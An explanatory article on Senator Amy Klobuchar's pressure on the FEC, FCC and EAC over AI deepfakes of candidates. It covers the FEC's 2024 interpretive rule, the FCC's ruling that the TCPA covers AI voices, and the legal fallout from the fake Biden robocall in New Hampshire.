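# Amy Klobuchar's pressure on the FEC and FCC over AI deception in elections

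## Klobuchar, the two agencies and what a senator can ask of them

Amy Klobuchar is a Democratic senator from Minnesota who, from 2023, pressed federal agencies to act against deepfakes of political candidates, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. She wanted the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, to declare that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deepfakes, and to require disclaimers within ads that contain AI-made content. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new rule and only published its interpretation of the existing ban. Her request to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, radio and television, concerned voice-cloning scams rather than elections. The FCC went further than the FEC, ruling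 in February 2024 that AI voices in calls fall under a 1991 law requiring consent for certain calls. The ruling came weeks after an automated call in New Hampshire faked Joe Biden's voice. Klobuchar also wrote to a third and much weaker body, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), and sponsored bills to give the agencies new powers and duties.

### Her offices in the Senate

Any member of Congress can write to an agency, but Klobuchar's committee seats gave her letters more weight than most. Until January 2025 she chaired the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, which oversees federal elections, and she was a senior member of the Judiciary and Commerce committees, as her office noted in its statement on the FCC ruling. A chair largely controls a committee's hearings and the timing of its votes. Klobuchar used that control to hold a hearing on 27 September 2023, officially recorded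 in *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (Senate Rules Committee, 2023), and to bring up three of her bills on AI and elections, which the committee approved in May 2024.

The committees also screen nominees to lead the agencies, with Rules reviewing those for the FEC and Commerce those for the FCC. This gave Klobuchar an indirect say in who would read her letters.

That influence shrank in January 2025, when Republicans took over the Senate and she lost the chair. She kept her seats on all three committees and became the third-ranking Democrat in the chamber, but she could now withhold mainly her own vote. On 30 April 2025 she told the Commerce Committee that she would probably not vote for Olivia Trusty, a Republican nominee to the FCC, on the Senate floor unless a Democratic nominee advanced too. The remark appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC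 Nominations* (2026), a collection of similar demands by her colleagues. In November 2026 the FCC still had only one Democrat, so the threat seems to have achieved little.

Klobuchar won the election for governor of Minnesota on 3 November 2026 and takes the oath on 4 January 2027. A temporary senator will fill her seat until a special election in November 2027, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). She will leave the Senate as her party regains the majority and, with it, the committee chairs.

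### Three commissions with different powers

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The president appoints its six commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The commission needs four votes to do almost anything of substance, including holding a hearing, making or repealing a rule, opening an investigation, issuing an advisory opinion, and going to court. Garrett (2025) points out in *Federal Election Commission*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, that four votes can be hard to find even when all six seats are full, because at least one commissioner has to cross party lines.

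Other agencies avoid ties with an odd number of seats. *What is the FEC*, from the Investigative Reporting Workshop, contrasts the FEC with the many bipartisan agencies where one party holds the majority at any given time. On a full FEC, neither party can act alone. According to the FEC's *Leadership and structure*, the aim is to encourage nonpartisan decisions, which makes sense for an agency that polices the parties' own money. The drawback is that a tied vote leaves things as they are.

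On 22 June 2023 the FEC's commissioners split 3–3 on whether to take the first step on a request for a rule about AI ads, which was to invite public comment (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The three Republicans voted against, and the request failed because it needed four votes. A tie like this is not clearly a finding about the law. Garrett notes that campaign lawyers disagree about deadlocks in enforcement cases. Some treat them as room to test the limits of the law, while others think they leave the question open.

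Vacancies have made it harder for the FEC to act. It lost its quorum, the minimum number of commissioners needed for formal decisions, on 30 April 2025, after two Republicans had resigned and President Trump had dismissed a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub, who disputes that he had the power to do so. Another Republican left that October, and two Democrats remained. Campaign finance law stayed in force, and the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases, but the FEC could not make rules or approve enforcement actions. Its backlog has passed 300 matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on the evening of 7 December 2026. With both in office, the FEC would have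 two members from each party and would still need four votes, so every decision would have to be unanimous.

The FCC has five seats with five-year terms, and the president picks the chair from among the commissioners. One party may hold a bare majority, so on a full commission three members of the same party can outvote the other two. The FCC regulates communications by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable, according to NTIA's *Federal Communications Commission (FCC)*, while the FEC regulates money and conduct in federal campaigns, whatever the channel. The FCC therefore has authority over a faked voice in a phone call, whoever is behind it, but mostly not over a faked video on a social media site. In November 2026 the FCC had three members, two of them Republicans, and *Senate Republicans Rush to Confirm Trump’s FCC Nominee* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Senate Republicans hoped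 to add a third Republican before they lost their majority.

Congress set up the EAC in 2002, after the disputed presidential count in Florida, to help election officials rather than command them. It gives out grants, tests voting equipment and shares advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)* (2026) explains that it can make binding rules on only two matters, the federal mail voter registration form and reports to Congress on a voter registration law. The EAC could not have made a deepfake rule, and Klobuchar did not ask for one. In January 2024, she and Susan Collins, a Republican senator from Maine, asked it to help state and local officials counter AI-made falsehoods about elections. The EAC has four seats and needs three votes to act, but one commissioner resigned in April 2026 and the White House removed the remaining three on 9 July.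 It now cannot take official action even on the matters it controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026), its staff carry on without anyone to set policy.

### Petitions, rulings and letters

The formal route to a new rule starts with a petition for rulemaking, in which an outsider asks an agency to write or change a rule. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the FEC twice in 2023. In the second petition, which the FEC received on 13 July, the group asked the agency to amend its regulation on fraudulent misrepresentation to plainly cover deliberately false AI content about other candidates or parties.

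The FEC handles a petition in stages. The commissioners first vote on whether to publish it and invite public comment. After considering the comments, they decide whether to start a rulemaking, in which they draft, propose and adopt a rule. They voted unanimously in August 2023 to publish the second petition, and comments stayed open until 16 October. The process would have been slow even if the commissioners had wanted a rule. Dara Lindenbaum, who chaired the FEC that year, said a rule would probably not take effect during the 2024 presidential election, as Truthout reported in *FEC Faces Calls to Regulate Deceptive AI in Campaign Ads*. She said a campaign could get a faster answer by asking for an advisory opinion, which the FEC must issue within 60 days of a complete request.

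Members of Congress can submit public comments through the same process as anyone else. Fifty-one Democrats from the House and Senate commented in favour of Public Citizen's petition, as did the Partnership on AI, a coalition whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The law firm Holtzman Vogel opposed the petition. It did not defend deceptive AI ads, but argued that only Congress could forbid them.

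An agency can also say what existing law means without adding to it. An interpretive rule states in general terms how the agency reads a statute, and it creates no new duty. The FEC settled for one in September 2024. A declaratory ruling decides how an existing law applies to a disputed case. The FCC issued one in February 2024, and it suited the purpose well because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) already restricted calls with an "artificial" voice and carried penalties, so the FCC only had to say that AI voices count as artificial.

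A letter from members of Congress has no formal role in any of these procedures, though it can make it awkward for an agency not to respond. In July 2023, after the 3–3 vote, Klobuchar, Representative Adam Schiff of California and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wrote to the FEC asking it to reconsider and seek comment (Schiff, Luján and Klobuchar, 2023). If the FEC refused, they wanted a detailed summary of its reasons. Members can demand little more than that by letter. The commissioners did notice the pressure. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, Cooksey listed members of Congress among those who had called for regulation for more than a year, and explained why he had voted against it.

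A letter to an agency is worth even less when the agency can't vote on it. In July 2026, two House members, Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, brought the FEC their own AI request, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). The FEC then had two commissioners, too few to vote on it.

### How Klobuchar sees the problem

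Klobuchar starts from the claim that voters cannot reliably tell a fake from a real recording. Maryland Matters' *Senators warn that AI could disrupt upcoming elections* (2023) reports that she called this prospect "untenable for democracy" at the September 2023 hearing. At another Rules Committee hearing, in 2024, she said that deepfakes had attacked candidates of both parties and that "you can't even tell it's not the candidate", according to the Royal Examiner's *AI Disinformation, Threats to Poll Workers Top U.S. Senate Panel List*. A letter she signed with about 50 other lawmakers made the more cautious claim that fraudulent video and audio were becoming harder for voters to identify. That claim is easier to defend, since some fakes are crude and others are exposed within hours.

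The material that worried Klobuchar was already circulating. In June 2023 a Twitter account associated with Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign released an ad with AI-made images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist whose handling of COVID-19 many conservatives resented. The ad mixed the fakes with real photographs of the two men, which made the fakes harder to spot. Never Back Down, a political committee supporting DeSantis, used an AI version of Trump's voice in an ad to read an attack on Iowa's governor. Trump had written those words on his own social media site but had never spoken them. Clips like this make a rule hard to draft because the recording is fake even though the quotation is accurate.

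A city election offers a clearer example of the harm. On the eve of Chicago's mayoral vote in February 2023, a Twitter account posing as a news outlet posted audio of a voice that sounded just like candidate Paul Vallas playing down police brutality. Twitter soon removed it, but thousands of people had already shared it. Vallas did not blame the clip for his eventual defeat, but he said a fake does damage even after it is exposed. The FEC could not have acted in any case, because its authority covers only federal elections.

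The DeSantis examples partly support Klobuchar's claim that both parties are targets, although in these cases Republicans were faking a fellow Republican. Republican support in Congress came later. No Republican signed the July 2023 letter, and by mid-August none had cosponsored her first bill on the subject, as Inside Political Law noted in *FEC Seeks Comment on AI Petition After Earlier Deadlock* (2023). In September, two Republicans, Collins and Josh Hawley of Missouri, joined her in introducing a bill to ban deceptive AI fakes of federal candidates. The public was perhaps ahead of both parties. In an AP-NORC poll that October, 66% of adults favoured a federal ban on AI-made content with false or misleading images in political ads.

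Klobuchar wants agencies to use the law they have and Congress to write more. In a comment to the FEC, she, Schiff and Luján argued that deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads already violates the fraudulent misrepresentation provision. She called the FCC ruling a big step and said more needed to be done. When Google announced in September 2023 that election advertisers would have to disclose AI content, she welcomed the move but said the country could not rely only on voluntary commitments (Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, *Klobuchar Statement on Google’s Announcement Requiring Disclosure on Political Ads*).

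The two parts of Klobuchar's position are in slight tension, because saying that Congress must pass a law against deepfakes supports those who doubt that the FEC already has one. The two are consistent if the existing provision covers some fakes but not others, which is roughly what Public Citizen's own lobbyist, Craig Holman, conceded about AI content in political ads. The FEC's answer depended on how much the provision covers.

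### Main events, May 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Klobuchar and Representative Yvette Clarke introduce the REAL Political Ads Act |
| 22 June 2023 | FEC splits 3–3 on inviting comment on Public Citizen's first petition |
| 13 July 2023 | Schiff, Luján and Klobuchar write to the FEC; Public Citizen's second petition arrives |
| August 2023 | FEC votes unanimously to invite comment |
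| September 2023 | Klobuchar and colleagues introduce the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act; Rules Committee holds its AI hearing |
| November 2023 | Klobuchar and Collins write to the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission about voice cloning |
| January 2024 | Robocall in New Hampshire fakes Biden's voice; Klobuchar and Collins write to the EAC |
| February 2024 | FCC rules that the TCPA covers AI voices |
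| May 2024 | Rules Committee approves three of Klobuchar's AI election bills |
| September 2024 | FEC declines to write a rule and issues an interpretive rule |
| January 2025 | Klobuchar's time as Rules Committee chair ends |
| 30 April 2025 | FEC loses its quorum |
| 9 July 2026 | EAC loses its last commissioners |
| 3 November 2026 | Klobuchar wins the election for governor of Minnesota |
| 7 December 2026 | Senate due to vote on two FEC nominees |

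## The letters to the FEC and the rule it declined to write

### From inviting comments to requiring disclaimers

Public Citizen filed its first petition on 16 May 2023, asking the FEC to specify, in a regulation or guidance, that the fraudulent misrepresentation provision applies to deliberately deceptive AI ads. After the FEC split 3–3 on 22 June, Public Citizen called the commission's refusal even to invite comments "highly irregular".

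The three Republicans who voted no objected on the technical ground that Public Citizen had not named the regulation it wanted the FEC to amend, and also argued that the FEC had no power to make such a rule. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* quotes Allen Dickerson, one of the three, as saying that the FEC could police only two kinds of fraud: an agent of one candidate posing as an agent of another, and a person raising money by falsely claiming to act for a campaign. Dickerson had supported asking Congress for wider powers. The tie made a rule look closer than it was, because Lindenbaum, the Democratic chair, also doubted that the FEC had jurisdiction. She voted to invite comments because they might give the FEC or Congress ideas.

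Klobuchar, Schiff and Luján sent their first letter on 13 July with 47 other members of Congress. The text published by Luján's office lists ten senators and 40 House members. The signers argued that the FEC clearly had authority over deceptive AI ads because it had enforced the provision before, but they asked only for a public comment period, not a rule.

The same day, Public Citizen filed a second petition to replace the one the lawmakers were asking the FEC to reconsider. Public Citizen's *Second Submission* (2023) names the regulation, 11 C.F.R. 110.16, and argues at more length that the FEC has the authority to amend it. On 10 August all six commissioners voted to invite comments on the new petition.

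The letter probably did less to bring about that vote than the new petition. Public Citizen had removed the technical objection, and inviting comments did not commit anyone to a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) notes that some commissioners still seemed to doubt their authority at the August meeting, which suggests that the Republicans had changed their votes but not their view of the law. The letter may still have made a second refusal more awkward. Public Citizen endorsed the letter, according to the Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján, so the letter and the petition look like parts of one campaign, and their effects are hard to separate.

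The second letter, dated 3 October, asked for much more. Schiff, Luján and colleagues (2023) urged the FEC to state explicitly that the provision applies to deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads, and to require disclaimers on ads that include AI-generated content. The letter had 52 signatories, and the number of senators rose from ten to 18. Again no Republican signed, not even Collins or Hawley. The only non-Democrats on either letter were Bernie Sanders, who signed both, and Angus King, who signed the second. Both are independents who sit with the Democrats in the Senate.

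The lawmakers' request for disclaimers went further than Public Citizen's petition. The petition would have let a campaign avoid liability for a fake by clearly disclosing it, while the lawmakers wanted a disclaimer on any ad with AI-generated content, whether or not it deceived anyone. The fraudulent misrepresentation provision contains no such requirement. Other parts of campaign finance law require many ads to identify who is responsible for them, but not to disclose the use of AI. Klobuchar's May 2023 bill would have created that duty, which suggests that the FEC did not already have clear authority to impose it.

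### What the provision bans

The U.S. Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021) gives the text of the provision, 52 U.S.C. 30124, which has two parts.

| | Part (a), from 1976 | Part (b), added in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey it | Federal candidates, their employees and their agents | Everyone |
| What it bans | Fraudulently presenting oneself, or a group one controls, as speaking, writing or acting for another candidate or party | Fraudulently presenting oneself as speaking, writing or acting for any candidate or party |
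| Further condition | The matter is damaging to that other candidate or party | The purpose is to solicit contributions or donations |
| Joint schemes | Bans willfully and knowingly taking part in a plan to do this | The same |

In their October letter, the lawmakers argued that deceptive AI content "directly violates" part (a) because the candidate behind it would be misrepresenting themselves to voters. Their argument leaves out that part (a) applies only when candidates pretend to be speaking or acting for someone else. A candidate can mislead voters in many other ways without breaking it.

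Public Citizen's better argument was that a candidate who puts invented words in a rival's mouth is in effect speaking "for" the rival, and that the fake hides who is really speaking. The Republican National Committee replied that the provision bans only impersonation. Its example, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, was the DeSantis campaign's images of Trump hugging Fauci. The DeSantis campaign had not claimed to be Trump's campaign or to act for it, so on this reading it had not broken the provision, even though the images were false.

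The Republican committee thinks only lies about who is behind an ad matter, while Public Citizen thinks lies about what a rival said or did can matter too. This affects what a campaign has to disclose, because a line saying who paid for an ad corrects the first kind of lie, but only a disclaimer about AI corrects the second.

The cases that Cooksey cites mostly support the narrower reading, although the lawmakers relied on the FEC's past enforcement. In one, the FEC found reason to believe that a Republican House campaign in California had broken the rule in 2000. The campaign mailed an attack on its Democratic opponent under the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats, and identified itself as the sender only in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. In a 1993 case, the FEC found no violation when a satirical Republican mailer attributed false statements to a candidate, because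 the mailer identified its real source. Public Citizen also weakened its own case by attaching a 2018 policy statement by Lee Goodman, then a commissioner. Goodman agreed that the FEC could enforce the provision, but argued that nobody should presume misrepresentation when an ad adequately identifies its sponsor.

The lawmakers presented a disputed reading of the law as settled. Public Citizen may still have been right, because the FEC decided those cases before anyone could cheaply produce a convincing recording of a rival, and a fake voice may mislead people about who is speaking in a way that a false quotation on paper does not.

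### A rival's ad, an outside group's ad and a fake appeal for money

Suppose a Senate candidate publishes a deepfake of a rival taking a bribe. If the ad openly names the candidate's campaign as its source, Public Citizen would still call it illegal unless it disclosed the fakery. Cooksey compares such ads to defamation, which is a matter for state courts, not the FEC. Past cases favour Cooksey here. The candidate would be at greater legal risk for disguising the video as a message from the rival's own campaign, because that resembles the letterhead case. A clip leaked anonymously by the candidate's staff falls in between, because voters would think they were hearing the rival but nobody would have claimed to represent the rival's campaign.

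The fake must also be damaging. Since 2002, the FEC has taken this to mean that the fake's makers intend to suppress votes for the person misrepresented. A fake bribe would easily meet that test. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many limits on political speech, argued that the Fauci images were harder to judge because viewers need a good deal of political context to see why a hug would hurt Trump.

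Both sides agree that part (a) does not apply to an independent group that runs the same bribery ad, unless the group is acting as a candidate's agent. In its October 2023 comment, Public Citizen acknowledged that a new rule would not stop abuses by outside groups. This is a large gap, because a candidate's supporters can run an ad that the candidate might get into trouble for running. Schiff has since proposed a bill, described in his office's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), that would close the gap by extending the ban to everyone. The bill would also drop the condition that the matter be damaging.

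The law most clearly covers fakes used to raise money. If a scammer clones a candidate's voice to ask for donations while pretending to act for the campaign, part (b) applies, regardless of who the scammer is or whether the candidate is harmed. In 2010 a federal court in Texas ruled against the founder of the Republican Victory Committee, who had raised nearly $50,000 by falsely presenting it as an official representative of the Republican Party. Using AI to make the appeals would not obviously have changed the result. But part (b) does not cover a group that shows a deepfake of a politician it opposes and asks for donations under its own name, because the group has not pretended to represent anyone else. Dickerson and a fellow Republican commissioner, Trey Trainor, also argued in a 2021 case that lying about how one will spend the money is not enough to violate part (b).

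### The decision of September 2024

The FEC received more than 2,000 comments and took until 19 September 2024 to decide, less than seven weeks before the presidential election. Torchinsky and Roberts (2024), in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, report that the commissioners first refused to start a rulemaking, 3–1 with two abstentions. They then voted 5–1 for a notice closing the petition and for the interpretive rule. Torchinsky and Roberts are lawyers at Holtzman Vogel, the firm that had opposed the petition.

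The commission reasoned in its formal notice, the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), that the fraudulent misrepresentation provision is "technology neutral" and already covers fraud committed with AI, so it would apply the law to particular technologies case by case. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that, under the interpretive rule, a person can commit fraudulent misrepresentation with AI, a forged signature, an altered document or any other means.

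The FEC's response gave the lawmakers very little. They had asked whether a deceptive deepfake of a rival breaks the law. The FEC answered only that using AI does not make a fraud legal, and did not say whether such a deepfake is the kind of fraud the law prohibits. It also did not require disclaimers.

Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, gave several reasons for voting against a rulemaking and considered each sufficient on its own. His main reason was that Congress had banned two narrow kinds of misrepresentation and had not asked the FEC to police lies in ads generally. He added that the FEC lacked technical expertise and had little evidence to work from, since it had not yet handled any enforcement matters or advisory opinions involving AI. He also thought a court would probably strike down a ban on deceptive AI ads under the First Amendment, because the ban would restrict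 political speech based on its content when less restrictive options, such as disclosure, were available.

That last argument works better against a ban than against the disclaimers Klobuchar wanted, since a disclaimer is a form of disclosure. Cooksey's argument about authority is stronger, but part of it is weaker than he suggests. He took the bills before Congress, including two of Klobuchar's, as evidence that the FEC did not yet have the power to act. One of them, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would bind any person, not just candidates, so Congress would need to pass it even if part (a) already covered a candidate's deepfake of a rival. His point about evidence has held up least well over time. He wrote that people could still tell much AI-made content from the real thing, but by June 2026 the legal briefing *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) was describing campaign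 deepfakes as almost indistinguishable from real voices and likenesses.

Trainor made a similar case in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence is free speech, let’s treat it that way* (2024), and asked how the FEC would decide how much AI in an ad is too much. The objection is fair, because the lawmakers set no minimum in their October letter. Taken literally, their disclaimer could have applied to an ad that used AI only to generate a background.

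The Democratic commissioners were split. Klobuchar had persuaded Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard that there was a problem, but not that the FEC should solve it with a new rule. According to Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes*, they declined to support the petition and helped to write the interpretive rule instead. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) called the rule an important bipartisan step but only "a small piece of the puzzle", and hoped that Congress would pass the Klobuchar bills that the Senate Rules Committee had approved.

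Weintraub was the only commissioner who supported the petition. She accepted that the law was limited, but argued that the FEC could have explained how it would recognise fraudulent misrepresentation, what difference a disclaimer makes and whether a deepfake has to be deliberately deceptive. She also thought that the commission could have finished a rule before the election if it had worked faster. Her position seems the most reasonable of the three. Such a rule would not have covered outside groups, but it would have clarified the law for campaigns.

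Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, dismissed the interpretive rule as settling "a question that was never in doubt". But in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, he noted that the FEC had left the status of deepfakes open, and said the group would ask it to rule against specific ones as they appeared. Schiff introduced a House bill on AI in political ads with Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, in the week of the decision. Issue One's *The FEC has abdicated its responsibility* argued, much as Klobuchar had, that clarifying the existing ban was common sense but no long-term substitute for action by Congress.

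### An FEC that cannot decide cases

The FEC's case-by-case approach depends on having a quorum, which it lost just over seven months after the September 2024 decision. Of the six commissioners who voted then, only Lindenbaum and Broussard remain. On 2 December 2026, Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that this was the FEC's longest stretch without a quorum in half a century.

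People can still file complaints with the FEC, but it cannot rule on them. Raw Story's *'We are hobbled': Election watchdog at standstill before midterms after Trump disruption* (2026), drawing on reporting by CBS News, says that the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties in the 12 months before May 2025. As of October 2026 it had resolved no cases since then, and its backlog had grown from 154 cases to 307 in a year. It also cannot issue advisory opinions, which Lindenbaum had recommended to campaigns as a faster route.

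Unlike both of Klobuchar's letters, the request that Lawler and Gottheimer sent in July 2026 had a Republican signature. Gottheimer had also signed the first of Klobuchar's letters, but the new request was mainly about chatbots that give voters wrong or biased answers (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). The two members asked the FEC, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency to coordinate against AI threats to the midterms and to work more closely with AI companies. They did not ask for a ruling on deepfake ads. The FEC's staff could perhaps have helped with some of what they requested without a vote.

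Meanwhile, AI ads had become common. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, made deepfakes of the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reciting written comments, according to Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes two other ad campaigns. Citizens for Sanity, a Republican political committee, spent six figures on ads with a fake Talarico singing in a dress. In Kentucky, an ad used realistic AI footage to show Representative Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen, though it opened by saying it was satirical and made with AI.

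Even a full FEC could probably have done little about these. The Talarico and Schumer fakes came from a party committee and an outside group, and part (a) binds neither unless it acts as a candidate's agent. The Massie ad disclosed its use of AI, which would probably have satisfied Public Citizen. Candidates used AI too. Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat who ran in the Texas Senate primary and had signed both letters to the FEC, drew criticism for an ad that used AI to make her crowd look bigger. Part (a) does not cover that ad, because Crockett was not pretending to act for a rival, but the disclaimer requirement she and her colleagues had asked for in 2023 would have covered it.

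More than 30 states had passed laws on such ads by June 2026, and some enforcement has moved to the states. VanderHart (2026) reported in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* that Oregon's secretary of state was investigating in July whether an AI-made campaign video had broken the state's disclosure law. Jonathan Lockwood, a former candidate for Congress, had depicted political rivals in a series of outlandish videos.

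## The fake Biden robocall and the FCC's ruling on AI voices

### The call and the man behind it

Early on the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democratic voters got an automated call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The voice used one of Biden's favourite words, "malarkey", and told them to "save your vote for the November election". The next day, the state attorney general's office told voters to ignore the message and explained that voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit*, 2024).

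Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs what he did from his emails, his texts and an interview with investigators. He wrote the script and sent it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, who turned it into speech with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. The magician received $150. Kramer then gave the recording and a list of voters to Voice Broadcasting, a firm that makes automated calls, which had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening. The number of people called is less clear, though Kramer told investigators he had sent the call to 5,000 registered Democrats.

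Kramer also falsified the caller ID, using the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The former chair was treasurer of a committee urging Democrats to write in Biden, who was not on the ballot, and Kramer found the number in the committee's FEC filings. The message told listeners to call that number to stop further calls. Confused voters interrupted the former chair, who was at dinner and spent that night and the next day correcting the misinformation.

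Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the nomination, but both Kramer and the Phillips campaign said the campaign had known nothing about the call. Kramer said he wanted to warn the public about AI, but his behaviour afterwards does not fit that explanation well. He told the magician nobody could trace the call, asked him to delete their emails, and admitted responsibility only after the magician had gone public a month later.

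The call resembles the Orange County letterhead case, since Kramer disguised an attack on Biden's campaign as a message from Biden's own side. But the FEC probably could not have punished him, because he said he wasn't working for anyone and he was not asking for money. The rule Klobuchar wanted from the FEC would not have changed that.

### Two FCC penalties, an acquittal and an unpaid fine

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. It imposed the fine under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans false caller ID information sent with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC treated the fake voice as further evidence of Kramer's intent, but it could have fined him under the same law even if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

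The case against Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried 3,978 of the calls, was also about caller ID. Phone companies attach a rating to each call showing how sure they are that the caller has a right to use the number displayed. Lingo gave these calls the top rating. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo did not check the number but relied on assurances from Life Corporation, a customer of 16 years whose equipment Voice Broadcasting used. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty, then settled for $1 million and a promise of stricter checks.

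New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports Kramer's argument that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned. His lawyers added that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. These arguments depended on the odd circumstances of that primary, so the verdict is a poor guide to how a jury would treat a deepfake call before an ordinary election.

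Kramer lost a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call. He never responded to the suit, so the court accepted the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. A magistrate judge found him liable under the TCPA, the Voting Rights Act and two state election laws (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025). She put the damages at $2,500 per voter and tripled them because he had acted knowingly. All three voters had realised the call was fake and voted anyway. The district judge approved the award in November 2025 and an order barring Kramer from similar schemes.

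Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500 in damages or the FCC's fine, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that December. He had 30 days to pay the fine, according to CyberScoop's *FCC hits operative behind New Hampshire robocall with $6 million fine*. After that, collecting the money is up to the Justice Department, which does not seem to have sued him. Klobuchar has cosponsored the FCC Legal Enforcement Act, which would let the FCC itself go to court over illegal robocalls.

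### The letter to the EAC

Klobuchar responded to the call by writing to the EAC, which had no power to punish Kramer. On 30 January, Klobuchar and Collins (2024) asked it to give state and local officials comprehensive guidance on defending against AI-generated disinformation, and to make sure those officials knew what help was available. The EAC had published some initial guidance the previous August. The senators cited the Biden call and deepfakes of Republican presidential candidates.

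The choice of agency was sensible because the FCC and the state were already investigating, and election officials have to tell voters when a message is false. The senators also mentioned in the letter their bill against deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates. That bill would have applied to a call like Kramer's, according to CBS News' *Senators push federal commission to help defend voters from artificial intelligence disinformation*.

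In mid-February the EAC voted unanimously to let election officials spend federal funds on countering AI-made disinformation. *Susan Collins, Amy Klobuchar Celebrate Approval of Federal Funds* (Tomic, 2024) quotes Klobuchar as saying the vote came "after Senator Collins and I called on it to take action". The timing supports her, as the vote came about two weeks after the senators' letter. But the letter had asked for guidance, and the EAC gave permission to spend money, which helps only states that have funds left and want to use them this way. Klobuchar later sought a law requiring the EAC to write guidelines.

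### How a 1991 law came to cover cloned voices

The TCPA bans most calls to cellphones and home lines that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the person called has given prior express consent. Congress did not define either kind of voice when it passed the law in 1991. The FCC's declaratory ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) applies the law to AI-generated voices. The commissioners adopted it unanimously on 2 February and released it on 8 February.

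The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words, and that the same is true of a voice the software invents. If AI plays back recorded speech, the voice is prerecorded. The FCC also relied on its 2020 ruling on soundboards, which let a call-centre worker press buttons to play recorded phrases. It had decided that these calls needed consent even though a live worker chose the phrases. By the same logic, a company cannot avoid the law by arguing that its AI is as good as a live agent.

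Nobody who commented to the FCC opposed these conclusions, and a federal appeals court had already described an artificial voice in similar terms in 2023. According to the law firm Cooley's *FCC* (2024), the ruling took effect at once because the commission said it was clarifying existing rules, not making new ones.

Kramer's fake Biden message was a recording, so the TCPA covered it whether or not the voice was artificial. The magistrate judge found him liable under that law without citing the FCC's ruling. The ruling probably matters more for AI that holds a conversation and generates its answers as it goes, because that speech is harder to classify as prerecorded.

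The consent a caller needs to use an AI voice depends on the message and the kind of phone. Consent must be in writing for telemarketing, but not for political calls.

| Type of call | To a cellphone | To a home landline |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| Political message without advertising | Consent needed | No consent needed for up to three calls in 30 days, if the caller honours requests to stop |
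| Delivery notices, bank fraud alerts, medical reminders | No consent needed within FCC limits | No consent needed within FCC limits |
| Telemarketing | Written consent needed | Written consent needed |

The caller must also say at the start who is responsible for the call. Kramer's call probably would not have qualified for the landline exemption anyway, because the number it gave for stopping further calls belonged to someone who had nothing to do with the call.

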